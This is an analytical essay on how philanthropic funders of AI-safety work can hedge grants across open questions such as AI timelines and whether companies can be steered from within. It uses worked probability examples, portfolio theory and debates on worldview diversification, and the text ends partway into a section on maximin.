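# Hedging AI strategy: funding approaches that pay off under opposite answers to the same uncertainty

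## What it means to fund both sides of an uncertainty

In philanthropy, hedging means deliberately funding approaches that would succeed under opposite answers to the same open question. It matters for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because funders disagree about a few large questions whose answers may come too late to redirect the money. These questions include how soon AI will transform society and whether the companies that build the most capable systems will act on safety concerns that researchers raise with them.

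A foundation that does not know whether anyone can steer AI companies from within might fund both a campaign for governments to halt the training of more capable models and researchers who work with the companies on testing and safeguards. It makes both grants because it expects one to disappoint but cannot tell which. If company leaders change what they build in response to the research, the safeguards may do a great deal of good and the campaign rather little. If commercial pressure overrides the researchers' findings, their work will change almost nothing, and outside political force may be the only way to change what the companies build.

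The question that divides the two grants is a crux, which is an unsettled question whose answer would change which approach is best. A funder may not know who will win the next election, but if the same grants look best under either winner, the election is not a crux for that funder. The campaign is an example of pause advocacy, or public or political work to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. The researchers' work is company engagement, which means working with or inside AI companies to make their systems and policies safer.

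An approach's exposure to a crux is how much better or worse it does under one answer than under the other. To use invented numbers, suppose the foundation's whole budget, spent on company engagement, would achieve 10 units of good if people inside can steer the companies and 1 unit if they cannot. Spent on pause advocacy, the same budget would achieve 2 units if they can and 6 if they cannot. Subtracting the "cannot" result from the "can" result gives engagement an exposure of +9 and advocacy an exposure of −4. The two approaches have opposite exposure because the signs differ, meaning that each does better under the answer that is worse for the other. A hedge funds approaches with opposite exposure to the same crux, so that something does well under either answer. If half the money achieves half the good, an even split yields 6 units if insiders can steer the companies and 3.5 if they cannot,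 compared with 10 and 1 for engagement alone.

A foundation might make the same two grants just because its programme officers have different tastes. Nobody there would have asked which uncertainty both grants depend on, or how much value each would lose if the answer went against it, so nobody would notice if next year's grants all relied on the same answer.

### Why a hundred grants can amount to one bet

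Hedging and diversification deal with different risks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Diversification spreads money over many projects so that their separate failures average out.

Funding both sides appeals to grantmakers because almost any grant for AI safety could backfire. The research might occupy good people on a dead end, help companies build powerful systems faster, or make a dangerous product look respectable. Uncertainty about whether an approach does good or harm on balance is called sign uncertainty, and a grantmaker may think any single grant is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. One answer is to make a great many grants, treating each as the toss of a coin weighted slightly towards good, so that the total will very probably be positive.

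Many grants that are each only slightly more likely to help than harm will probably do good overall, as long as their outcomes are independent. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of equal size, each with a 55% chance of doing one unit of good and a 45% chance of doing one unit of harm. The chance that at least 51 help, making the total positive, is about 82%. There is a 5% chance of an exact tie and a 13% chance of net harm. With 1,000 such grants, the chance of net good passes 99.9%.

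If all 100 grants instead rest on one assumption, such as that safety research reduces more danger than it creates by speeding up the building of dangerous systems, then every grant helps if the assumption is true and harms if it is false. If the assumption has a 55% chance of being true, the chance of net good is also 55%, the same as for a single grant, and another 900 grants of the same kind would not change it. The expected total is 10 units of good whether the grants are independent or all depend on the same assumption, but the standard deviation is about 10 units in the first case and about 100 in the second.

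Finance distinguishes idiosyncratic risk, which is particular to one project and averages out over many independent projects, from systematic risk, which many projects share because they rest on the same assumption. Adding similar projects does not reduce systematic risk. If each grant's result has variance *v*, and the average covariance between pairs of grants is *c*, then the average result of *n* grants has variance *v*/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*c*. As *n* grows, *v*/*n* shrinks towards zero and the variance of the average approaches *c*.

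The shared assumption can do this damage even if it only partly determines whether each grant helps. Suppose the assumption has a 50% chance of holding, and each grant has a 70% chance of helping if it holds and a 40% chance if it fails. Any single grant still has a 55% chance of helping, and the correlation between any two grants is only about 0.09, which a reviewer of past results could easily miss. Yet the chance that all 100 together do net good drops to about 51%, because their combined result depends almost entirely on the assumption. Success is nearly certain if it holds and has a probability below 2% if it fails.

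The same structure appears in the theory of voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority decisions on a question with two possible answers. It assumes that individual voters are competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Jurors who have all read the same misleading newspaper are not independent, so having more of them helps little. A careful defender of the many-coins view would accept this and add that one very bad grant can outweigh dozens of decent ones. But then funders mainly need to find out what their grants have in common, and counting the grants helps very little.

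That is hard because people seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and time, gives the example of donors who all rely on GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Even if they give to many different charities, they will all miss any company that could have done more good than a charity. A commenter on the post suggests looking at everything a fund has paid for and asking what belief all of it seems to depend on. This tends to reveal more than asking the people who run the fund what they are uncertain about, because they won't mention a belief that none of them doubts.

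Dung and Mai (2025) do similar arithmetic for technical safeguards in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They study defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent. If each fails exactly when the others do, they fail together once in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai then check seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. The techniques that are easiest to adopt, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, share almost all their weak points. Two more radical proposals avoid most of those weak points but reduce performance or add labour so much that competing companies may refuse to use them. These assessments are theoretical,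 and Dung and Mai call them exploratory, so the particular verdicts deserve limited weight. Their advice still applies to grants. A technique that fails more often can deserve priority over a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions.

Two independent projects can both fail by bad luck. Hedging requires a stronger link, in which two projects have opposite exposure to a crux and the answer that hurts one helps the other. This link lets a funder deal with systematic risk, but it also offsets gains. Suppose the funder moves 50 of the 100 grants to projects that do one unit of good if the shared assumption is false and one unit of harm if it is true. The total is then zero under both answers, so the funder has removed the risk but also the benefit of giving.

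A hedge is useful only where approaches do more good when they are right than harm when they are wrong. Suppose each grant does three units of good if it backs the right answer and one unit of harm if it backs the wrong one. Splitting 100 grants evenly between the two answers then achieves a net 100 units of good whichever is true. Putting all 100 on an answer with a 55% chance of being right would achieve 120 units on average, but with a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm. A funder who cares only about the average would therefore not hedge. If each further grant on one side achieves less than the one before, however, the even split can also have the higher average.

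### Opposite exposure and opposite direction

A funder who backs both sides of a question is sometimes paying people to undo each other's work, but two approaches can pay off under opposite answers without working against each other.

The clearest counterexample is disagreement about timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be before AI has transformative effects. A funder who expects those effects within three years might pay for safeguards that companies can add to next year's models. One who expects them in twenty years might pay to train doctoral students, who will do their best work in the 2030s and 2040s. If the short estimate is right, the students will finish too late to matter much. If it is wrong and the long one is right, the field will need those students, and the safeguards may be obsolete long before the dangerous systems exist. The two programmes are useful under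 opposite timelines, but training students does not weaken the safeguards, and the programmes compete only for money and staff.

A funder who is unsure whether a particular AI bill would lower the risk might pay for one campaign to pass it and another to defeat it. These campaigns also have opposite exposure, since the one for the bill does good if the bill is sound and the one against it does good if it is not. But they push in opposite directions on the same vote. If each moves the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points, the effects cancel, so the funding does no good under either answer even though the funder has formally backed both.

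Exposure is about how the world turns out to be. Direction is about what the projects do to each other's targets, and the two can vary separately:

| | Projects do not push against each other | Projects push against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite exposure | Safeguards for next year's models, and doctoral training for the 2040s (crux: how soon transformative AI arrives) | Campaigns for and against the same AI bill (crux: whether the bill would lower the risk) |
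| Same exposure | Two research teams whose findings matter only if companies act on them (crux: whether anyone can steer companies from within) | A campaign for national AI rules that override state laws, and a campaign to keep the state laws (crux: whether governments can enforce rules on AI companies) |

The upper left cell is where a hedge works best, and the lower right is the worst. Both campaigns in the lower right cell are worthless if governments cannot enforce rules on AI companies, so funding two of them offers no protection against that possibility. If governments can enforce rules, each campaign spends its money cancelling out the other. A funder who counts organisations, or who takes public quarrels between grantees as proof of a balanced portfolio, might mistake this pair for a hedge.

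Many real pairs of approaches fall between the columns. One approach can unintentionally raise or lower another's chance of success, an effect called interference. Pause advocacy and company engagement belong in the upper row, but people disagree about whether a loud campaign makes companies more willing to make concessions to the researchers they work with or less willing to let them in at all.

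### Two earlier versions of the idea

The case for spreading AI safety money across assumptions is nearly a decade old. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute essay, Krakovna (2017) wanted research teams to work from different assumptions because nobody knew what the design, algorithms or objectives of advanced AI would be. That way, at least some of the assumptions would turn out to be right. Her main example is whether future systems will resemble present ones. Researchers who think so tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who doubt it tend to derive safety properties from first principles. She also describes other divisions, such as whether to write a safety rule explicitly or have the system learn it from human feedback, and whether a future AI will be one unified agent or an assembly of separate parts.

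On this view, a research programme is worth funding if it covers a reasonable assumption that no other programme covers. Krakovna defends the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on this ground, though she calls its theoretical approach somewhat controversial. She also suggests that grantmakers could choose by lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter.

She therefore saw that funders should spread money across assumptions rather than projects. She did not claim that the research programmes pay off under opposite answers, and many do not. For example, work from first principles could stay useful even if future systems look much like today's. The worst outcome she considers is that research ends up useless; she does not consider that it might do harm or get in another team's way. Because she was writing only about technical research, her map also leaves out whether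 the companies building AI will use what the researchers discover, a crux for every programme on it.

*Worldview Diversification* (2016) is by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. By a worldview he means a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and by worldview diversification he means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the foundation finds highly plausible. His case depends on strong uncertainty between worldviews and on diminishing returns, which means that each additional dollar spent on one approach achieves less than the last. He is explicit that the purpose is not to avoid failure. A foundation that does no good in some year does not go bankrupt, so it can be risk neutral and care only about the expected result.

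His leading example shows how this differs from a hedge. By his foundation's estimates, campaigns to free hens from cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good if chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way. The value of the hen campaigns depends heavily on which answer is right, while malaria nets save the same number of lives either way. Funding both does some good under either answer, but the nets do no better if the hen campaigns turn out to do no good.

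Karnofsky's worldviews also involve a different kind of uncertainty, because they mix questions of fact with questions of value. He doubts that the good they achieve can always be compared on a single scale. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) takes up this problem and objects that a simple form of the scheme leaves a funder with inconsistent relative values. The objection has less force against a hedge over a factual crux within one cause. The pause campaign and the company researchers both aim to make an AI catastrophe less likely, so a funder can at least try to measure them in the same units.

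Karnofsky comes nearest to the problem of shared cruxes in an aside. He writes that working in many causes should bring the foundation's actual results closer to its expected results over time, but only to a limited degree, because it is making few bets and there are "common elements to the reasoning and approach we bring to each". He does not say what those elements are or how to offset them, and he treats AI risk as one cause among several. A foundation could follow his advice, with separate budgets for hen welfare, malaria and AI, and still stake its whole AI budget on the belief that AI companies will listen.

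## When backing both sides raises the expected result

A foundation may be right to stake its whole AI budget on one belief if it cares only about expected good and its money has constant returns, so that twice the money does twice the good. Expected good is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier invented example, company engagement achieves 10 units if insiders can steer the companies and 1 if they cannot, while pause advocacy achieves 2 if they can and 6 if they cannot. If the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that insiders can steer, engagement alone has an expected value of 6.4 units, advocacy alone 3.6, and an even split 5. Every dollar moved from engagement to advocacy therefore lowers the expected total. Splitting the budget does narrow the range of results, but this foundation doesn't value that.

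*Philanthropic diversification*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 1997 Slate article by Steven Landsburg for the basic argument that if a donor believes the first dollar will do the most good at some charity, the second dollar should go there too, and so on until the money runs out.

Real donors seldom give this way. Clair Null had 200 of them divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities with similar missions. Most gave to more than one development charity even when matching funds made some gifts go further than others, and so gave up matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. Null attributes two-thirds of the splitting to warm glow, the personal satisfaction of giving, and the rest appears to come from risk aversion. A funder who enjoys having grantees in both camps of a dispute therefore has some reason to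 question whether the split raises the expected result or is only satisfying.

### Risk aversion on other people's behalf

Many people would accept a slightly lower average result in exchange for a safer one, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that this preference can be rational. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that choices affecting other people differ from choices about one's own life, and that people making them should reject risk aversion and maximise the expected benefit to others. He accepts that donors who do this can still have practical reasons to split their giving, but he thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grantmaking institutions.

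His earlier paper, *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences...* (2015), allows a limited case for avoiding risk. A donor might reasonably do so in the short term to keep from losing the motivation to give. A foundation whose board would quit after a run of failures could use this argument, though it concerns the board's morale and has little to do with the merits of the grants.

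*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and is choosing between a charity that hands out bednets and one that treats children for worms. He thinks the bednets do slightly more good in expectation, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he gives everything to one, there is a 50% chance that his money achieves nothing. Splitting it might cut that to 25%. Greaves and colleagues point out that this is a reason to split only if Mustafa is averse to risk in the difference he himself makes, and that aversion to risk in how well the whole world goes gives him no such reason.

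They then show that the two kinds of aversion can conflict. Suppose that without the donor the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One option adds 10 either way, leaving the world at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, leaving it at 10 or 21. Anyone who cares about the world should take the second option, because both give a 50% chance of a world worth 10, but the other 50% brings 21 under the second option and only 20 under the first. Decision theorists say that the second option stochastically dominates the first: it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some. Yet a donor who is averse to achieving nothing may take the first.

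People often defend a hedge because something will pay off under either answer. If they want that certainty for its own sake, they are in the same position as the donor who takes the first option.

Another example from Greaves and colleagues supports hedging. Two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe option, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky options will work. Each donor dislikes the risk of achieving nothing, so both choose the safe option, and together they save four lives and do the harm twice. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm. Two funders on opposite sides of a crux can make the same mistake if each judges its own grants alone. Together, the two risky grants form a perfect hedge and have a higher expected value than the two safe ones.

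### Two projects and one crux

A risk-neutral funder has reason to hedge only if backing both sides can raise the expected result. The example below uses invented numbers to show how it can.

A crux has two possible answers, A and B, to which a funder assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The funder can afford two projects, each suited to one answer. A project has a 50% chance of success if its answer is right and none otherwise, and failure does no harm. Whichever answer is right, the projects succeed or fail independently of each other. A second success adds no value.

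An A project succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and a B project with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A funder who ranks projects one at a time would therefore fund two A projects. If A is right, at least one of them succeeds with probability 0.75, so the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If the funder backs one of each, exactly one project can succeed whichever answer is right, and it does so half the time, so the overall chance is 0.50.

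Funding one A project and one B project does better than funding two A projects, even though A is the better single bet. A second A project raises the chance of success by only 0.15, because in half the cases where it could succeed, the first has already succeeded. Adding a B project instead raises the chance by the full 0.20, because it can succeed only when the A project cannot.

If *p* is the probability of A, funding two A projects succeeds with probability 0.75*p*, funding two B projects with probability 0.75(1 − *p*), and funding one of each with probability 0.5. Splitting is therefore best only when *p* is between one third and two thirds. A funder who is 70% confident in A should fund two A projects, which gives a 0.525 chance of success instead of 0.5.

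The split slightly raises the variance, so lower variance does not explain the gain. A result that is one with probability *q* and zero otherwise has variance *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.2475 for two A projects and 0.25 for the split. Since success and failure are the only possible outcomes and the split has the higher chance of success, it stochastically dominates two A projects. Cautious and risk-neutral funders should therefore both prefer it.

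The result does depend on what a second success is worth:

| Value of successes | Two A projects | Two B projects | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is enough (chance of at least one) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Each counts equally (expected number) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both are necessary (chance of two) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |

When each success counts equally, the split cuts the variance from 0.54 to 0.25 but also lowers the average, so a risk-neutral funder should refuse it. The split cannot work if both successes are necessary.

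AI grants include all these kinds. If two campaigns want the same law, the second adds nothing once the first succeeds. But if a bill has to pass two chambers and each chamber needs its own campaign, winning in only one is useless. Research grants that each remove a separate small part of the danger are closer to the middle row, so a funder who mostly makes such grants has little reason to hedge.

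College applications are a case in which one success is nearly enough, since a student can attend only one college. Counsellors tell applicants to include some schools that will probably accept them, known as safeties, and some long shots, known as reaches. Ali and Shorrer (2025), in *Hedging When Applying*, support this advice with a model in which admissions decisions depend on each other. In the model, an applicant whom one school rejects is more likely to be rejected by more selective ones, and the best set of applications includes both safeties and reaches. The prevailing economic theories had implied that applicants should instead concentrate on the best schools they had a chance of getting into, according to the American Economic Association's *Diversifying college applications* (2026). Strong applicants do better at both safeties and reaches, so the two do not have opposite exposure.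 A safety is worth including because it accepts applicants whom the other schools have turned down, and the B project is worth including for a similar reason.

People may be bad at noticing when backing both sides helps. *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching* (Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants had an incentive to choose schools well. When the schools judged students on a common basis, participants aimed too high and left out attractive safety schools that would have helped them. Null's donors, by contrast, split their gifts when it cost them money. Neither group was choosing AI grants, but both results are a reason to calculate the expected result before trusting an instinct to split or concentrate funding.

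The harm from a shared assumption also depends on whether one success is enough. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) compares two models of a portfolio of 40 start-ups, each with a 4% chance of becoming a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion. The chance of no unicorns is 19.6% if the outcomes are independent and 32.4% if a common factor links them, although the expected number of unicorns is the same. The link makes no difference on average to an investor who values every unicorn equally, but an investor who needs just one is about 13 percentage points less likely to get it. The Center for Global Development uses similar reasoning about pandemic vaccines. It wants the United States to keep funding vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses and add several other technologies, to raise the odds of success and make it less likely that all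 the candidates fail together.

Whether splitting gives the better expected result also depends on how often projects succeed. If each project succeeds with probability *s* when its answer is right, splitting is better while *p* lies between (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*) and 1/(2 − *s*). For projects that succeed 90% of the time, that range runs from 9% to 91%. For projects that succeed 10% of the time, it is only 47% to 53%, because two projects on the same side will rarely both succeed, so the second is rarely redundant. Many AI grants have a low chance of success, so a donor who can afford only two will usually do better by putting both on the more likely side.

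With a larger budget, projects on the same side become partly redundant again. Suppose a funder can afford 100 projects, each with a 1% chance of success if its side is right. Backing both sides is now best when *p* is between about 27% and 73%. At 60%, the best split, 70 A projects and 30 B projects, gives a 40.7% chance of at least one success, compared with 38.0% for 100 A projects. This fits Snowden's view that the good reasons for splitting apply mainly to large institutions. But the gain is under three percentage points, and it would disappear if the two sides interfered with each other even slightly.

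### How to divide a larger budget

A foundation with millions of dollars has to decide how much to give each side. Let *x* be the share of the budget that goes to A, and let *f*(*x*) be the good that this share does if A is right. Money on the wrong side does nothing. The expected good is then

*p* *f*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *f*(1 − *x*).

If returns diminish, the best split is where moving a dollar between the sides in either direction gains nothing. At that split, *p* *f*′(*x*) = (1 − *p*) *f*′(1 − *x*), where *f*′ is the extra good from a little more money.

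Suppose returns grow as the square root of money, so that doing twice the good takes four times the money. The best share for A is then *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.36/0.52, or about 69%. If spending the whole budget on the right side would do one unit of good, this split has an expected value of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for putting everything on A. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, the best share for A is *p*.

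| Probability of A | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any share | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% | 84% | 70% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The best share depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. If doubling the money raises the good done by 87%, slightly less than under constant returns, the best share for A at *p* = 0.6 is 98%. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *risk aversion and investment for altruists*, calls logarithmic returns "fairly conservative for altruistic projects", which suggests that returns usually diminish more slowly than that. If so, the likelier side should get a share larger than its probability. But this is one writer's judgement about altruistic projects in general, and a young field with few experienced people to hire could run out of good projects faster.

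Under square-root or logarithmic returns, the less likely side always gets some money, however improbable it is, because on these curves the first few dollars spent on an empty side are extremely productive. But real organisations have a minimum size. If the formula gives the less likely side 1% of the budget, that may not cover a single salary, and the funder might as well spend everything on the likelier side.

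A better objection to hedging is that the likelier side, A, may have other things to fund. The formula treats everything on A's side as one pool of opportunities with diminishing returns. If A's side instead has two separate approaches, each with its own square-root returns, dividing the budget equally between them has an expected value of 0.85, well above the 0.72 from hedging with only one approach on each side. The best split across all three approaches gives 41% to each A approach and 18% to B. Hedging is still worthwhile, but B's share is down from 31%.

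The benefits in that calculation add up, so each approach's share depends on its own expected value, not on whether it pays off under the opposite answer. If a third A approach with the same expected value replaced the B approach, the best shares would stay the same. Diminishing returns within an approach are a reason to fund several approaches, but they do not show that any of them should be on the other side of the crux. To justify funding the other side, a funder needs evidence that the likelier side as a whole, and not just one grantee with a full budget, is running short of good projects, or that further successes there would mostly repeat what earlier ones had achieved.

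### What it is worth to learn the answer

If the funder in the two-project example could learn the answer before choosing, it would put both projects on the right side and have a 0.75 chance of success. Without the answer, its best chance is 0.50, from splitting the projects, so knowing the answer raises the chance of success by up to 0.25. If finding out costs as much as one project, the funder can back only one project, on the right side, with a 0.50 chance of success. That is no better than splitting, so the funder should pay at most half its budget, even for a perfect answer.

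Learning the answer is worth less to a funder that hedges. A funder committed to two A projects would gain 0.30 from learning it, raising its probability of success from 0.45 to 0.75. The answer is also worth less to a funder that is already confident. At *p* = 0.9, two A projects succeed with probability 0.675, so a perfect answer would add only 0.075.

Real research on a crux will be imperfect. If a study is right 80% of the time, following its result raises the chance of success by 0.10, to 0.60. If it is right only 60% of the time, the gain is just 0.01. In that case, a result favoring A raises the funder's confidence in A to 69%, just enough to commit, while a result favoring B lowers it to 50%, and the funder keeps splitting the money as before.

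A funder can also learn from its grants. Suppose it funds one A project and waits for the result. If the project fails, the probability of A falls from 60% to about 43%, so the next grant should go to B. The overall chance of success is 50%, the same as for funding both at once, but 30% of the time the first project succeeds and the funder doesn't need to spend money on the second. Waiting is therefore better than splitting if there is time.

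Brian Tomasik recommends spreading gifts over many new charities because it is hard to predict which will do best, and trying options that look slightly worse can show that they are better than they seemed. He limits the advice to cases where donors get real feedback. This seriously limits how far the advice applies to the AI cruxes. If a pause campaign fails, the cause may be a bad slogan or a crowded news week, so the funder learns little about whether insiders can steer AI companies.

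### Whether charitable bets compound

Investors have a further reason to spread their money, which *Uncorrelated Bets* applies to charity. In its example of two stocks, one has a 95% chance each year of multiplying an investment by ten and a 5% chance of wiping it out. The other has an even chance each year of doubling the money or leaving it unchanged. The first has a higher expected return, 9.5 times the investment compared with 1.5, but someone who puts everything into it every year has only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after a century. The post concludes that, because returns multiply from year to year, a movement that wants to grow should accept a somewhat lower expected value in return for bets that do not all fail together.

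Compounding alone does not show that a risk-neutral donor should back both sides. Putting everything into the first stock still yields the most money on average after 100 years, because the tiny chance of survival comes with a fortune 10¹⁰⁰ times the original stake. The strategy looks absurd because nobody could do 10¹⁰⁰ times as much good with that fortune, so the compounding argument also relies on diminishing returns. According to the post, people who value money logarithmically end up maximising its long-run growth. A gambler who maximises long-run growth on even-money bets with two possible outcomes stakes the same share *p* on A as in the logarithmic column above.

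A commenter objects that the comparison with investing fails at an earlier step, because profits go back into the fund, while most charitable grants benefit someone directly and bring in no new money for the next round. On this view, correlated bets are not bad in themselves, and a movement should choose the bets with the highest expected value unless it is trying to increase its own resources. This seems right for much of philanthropy, such as malaria nets, which save children but bring in no money for more nets.

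One commenter in the thread replies that people and reputation compound even when money does not, because good people with a good reputation attract more good people, and money and influence follow. Another accepts that most decisions may affect a movement's reputation but doubts that most organisations include this in their estimates. AI work probably depends more on people and reputation than distributing nets does, since campaigners and technical researchers both need years to build trust and skill.

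A funder who makes engagement grants for ten years has bet ten times on the same answer to the same crux, whether AI companies can be steered from within. If they can't be steered this year, they can't be steered next year either, unless something about them changes. The risk therefore doesn't average out over time, as it could with a stock that has a new chance of a good return each year.

Compounding is strongest when funding keeps an organisation open. One commenter imagines a charity that looks worse today but might look better later, and that may close without funding in the meantime. Funding it now can be right even though its expected value is lower. The commenter adds that refusing to fund one kind of work may discourage people from starting organisations to do it.

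Extending the two-project example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the funder makes two grants a year for two years and learns the answer after the first year. One success in either year is enough. An organisation that gets no grant in the first year closes, and nobody can rebuild it in time.

A funder who backs only A in the first year has a 94% chance of success if A is right and none if B is right, or 56% overall. A funder who backs both sides in the first year, then gives both second-year grants to the right side, has an 87.5% chance whichever answer is right. Splitting the first-year grants is now best when the probability of A is between about 7% and 93%. A funder can therefore benefit from backing an unlikely answer in the first year, even if they would never back it in a single round.

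The range is that wide only if organisations that close cannot be replaced and the answer arrives while there is still money to spend and something to spend it on. If new organisations can start immediately in the second year, the range shrinks back to between one third and two thirds. It shrinks by the same amount if the answer comes only after the most dangerous systems exist, because the second round of grants will then be too late.

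## When the probabilities or the signs are unclear

The funder in the last example knew how likely each answer was, and a grant to the wrong side wasted money but did no harm. Funders of AI work often don't know the probabilities, and a grant to the wrong side can do harm.

Suppose instead that a grant does *g* units of good if its side is right and *h* units of harm if that side is wrong, and that every unit counts equally. One grant to each side then achieves *g* − *h* whichever answer is right, as with the 100 grants split between two answers, so the probabilities make no difference. The pair is a hedge if *g* is larger than *h*, has no net effect if they are equal, and is certain to do net harm if *h* is larger.

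When the two sides differ in how much they gain or lose, the funder may need to fund them unequally. Suppose an A grant gains 6 if A is right and loses 4 if B is, while a B grant gains 2 if B is right and loses 1 if A is. Funding one of each produces a net gain of 5 if A is right but a net loss of 2 if B is. Funding three B grants for every A grant produces a net gain of 3 if A is right and 2 if B is. With constant returns, some ratio produces a net gain under both answers whenever the product of the two gains exceeds the product of the two losses (here, 12 against 4).

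Now suppose *g* = 3 and *h* = 2 on both sides, and the evidence places *p*, the probability of A, between 0.3 and 0.7 but gives the funder no reason to pick a number within that range. This is deep uncertainty, in which no single set of probabilities seems justified. On average, two A grants are worth 10*p* − 4 and two B grants are worth 6 − 10*p*.

| | Average if *p* = 0.3 | Average if *p* = 0.5 | Average if *p* = 0.7 | Result if A is right | Result if B is right |
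|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two A grants | −1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | −4 |
| Two B grants | 3 | 1 | −1 | −4 | 6 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No grants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either one-sided choice could be worth anything from −1 to 3, while the split is always worth 1. But a funder who settled on a single probability would have no reason to split. The split's value is the average of the two one-sided choices' values, so at least one of them is always worth at least as much. At *p* = 0.55, for example, two A grants are worth 1.5. Diminishing returns and redundant successes, the earlier reasons for splitting, are absent here, so the case for the hedge depends on refusing to name a probability. That can be reasonable, because nobody has a record of past AI transitions that would support 0.55 over 0.45, and which grant is better depends on which of the two is right.

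A funder could also get an expected value of 1, whatever the probability of A, by tossing a fair coin to choose one side and putting both grants on it. Unlike the split, this would end in either 6 units of good or 4 of harm. A funder who is not averse to risk would have no reason to prefer the split to the coin.

### Portfolios that look good on every view

St Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, argues that donors should not commit to a probability they cannot justify over the alternatives, and that with a well-chosen mix of grants they sometimes don't need to. Each grant in the mix may do harm on some view the donor finds plausible, but the mix as a whole can do good on every such view.

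*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* gives an example in which a donor chooses among three programmes. A health programme clearly helps people in poverty, but they may then eat more meat, and its effect on wild animals could be good or bad. A programme for farmed animals also has an uncertain effect on wild ones. A third helps wild animals and has only small effects on people and farmed animals. The table gives St Jules's illustrative ranges for the expected value of one unit of money, and the columns need not share a scale.

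| | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed-animal programme | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Wild-animal programme | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| One unit on health, four on farmed animals, five on wild animals | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

No single programme, and no mix of only two, is sure to do good in every column, but the mix of all three is. The farmed-animal work more than offsets the worst harm the health programme could do to farmed animals, and the wild-animal work more than offsets the worst harm the other two could do in the wild.

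St Jules draws two recommendations from the example. He considers it a requirement of rationality to avoid any option that is worse than some alternative on at least one plausible view and better on none. This rules out doing nothing, because the mix beats it in every column. He also recommends, more weakly and as a personal preference, choosing a portfolio that beats doing nothing on every plausible view, if one exists.

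In the two-grant example, only the weaker recommendation favours the hedge. The first recommendation rules out making no grants, but it permits two A grants, two B grants or the split, because each beats the others at some probability between 0.3 and 0.7. St Jules also sees a difficulty in the special status that the weaker recommendation gives to doing nothing. A donor who cares only about consequences has no obvious reason to compare every option with doing nothing.

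In a 2025 comment on the post, Nicolas Macé objected that the portfolio may be unnecessary. If a donor can add up a programme's effects on humans, farmed animals and wild animals, the worst total for the mix is a weighted sum of the worst totals for its parts, so it can be positive only if at least one part has a positive worst total. In St Jules's example, the worst totals per unit are −250 for the health programme, −10 for the farmed-animal programme and 80 for the wild-animal programme. The wild-animal programme alone therefore beats doing nothing. Spending all ten units on it would do at least 800 units of good, compared with at least 110 for the mix.

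St Jules accepted this for effects that a donor can add. He replied that some donors, perhaps including himself, cannot add them because they do not know how much a chicken's welfare counts compared with a person's. He also pointed out that his example lets all the worst cases happen together, though in practice the outcomes might be linked in a way that prevents this. For example, two programmes could each be worth anything from −1 to 2 but always total 1, if one did worse by exactly as much as the other did better. He thought such an exact link unrealistic but wondered whether a weaker one could keep the total positive.

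A hedge over a factual crux has the structure he described. In the two-grant example, one A grant is worth 5*p* − 2 and one B grant is worth 3 − 5*p*. Each could be worth anything from −0.5 to 1.5, but together they are always worth 1, because any change in *p* that lowers the value of one raises the value of the other by the same amount. So even when the funder measures everything in one unit, neither grant alone reliably beats doing nothing, but the pair does. Macé's objection therefore does not apply, and St Jules's argument is stronger for this kind of crux than for his own example, provided that the funder knows *g* and *h*.

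### Choosing by the worst case

Some rules for choosing without probabilities do lead to the split. One is maximin, under which the funder chooses the option whose worst result is best. The worst result is −4 for either one-sided choice, 0 for no grants and 1 for the split.

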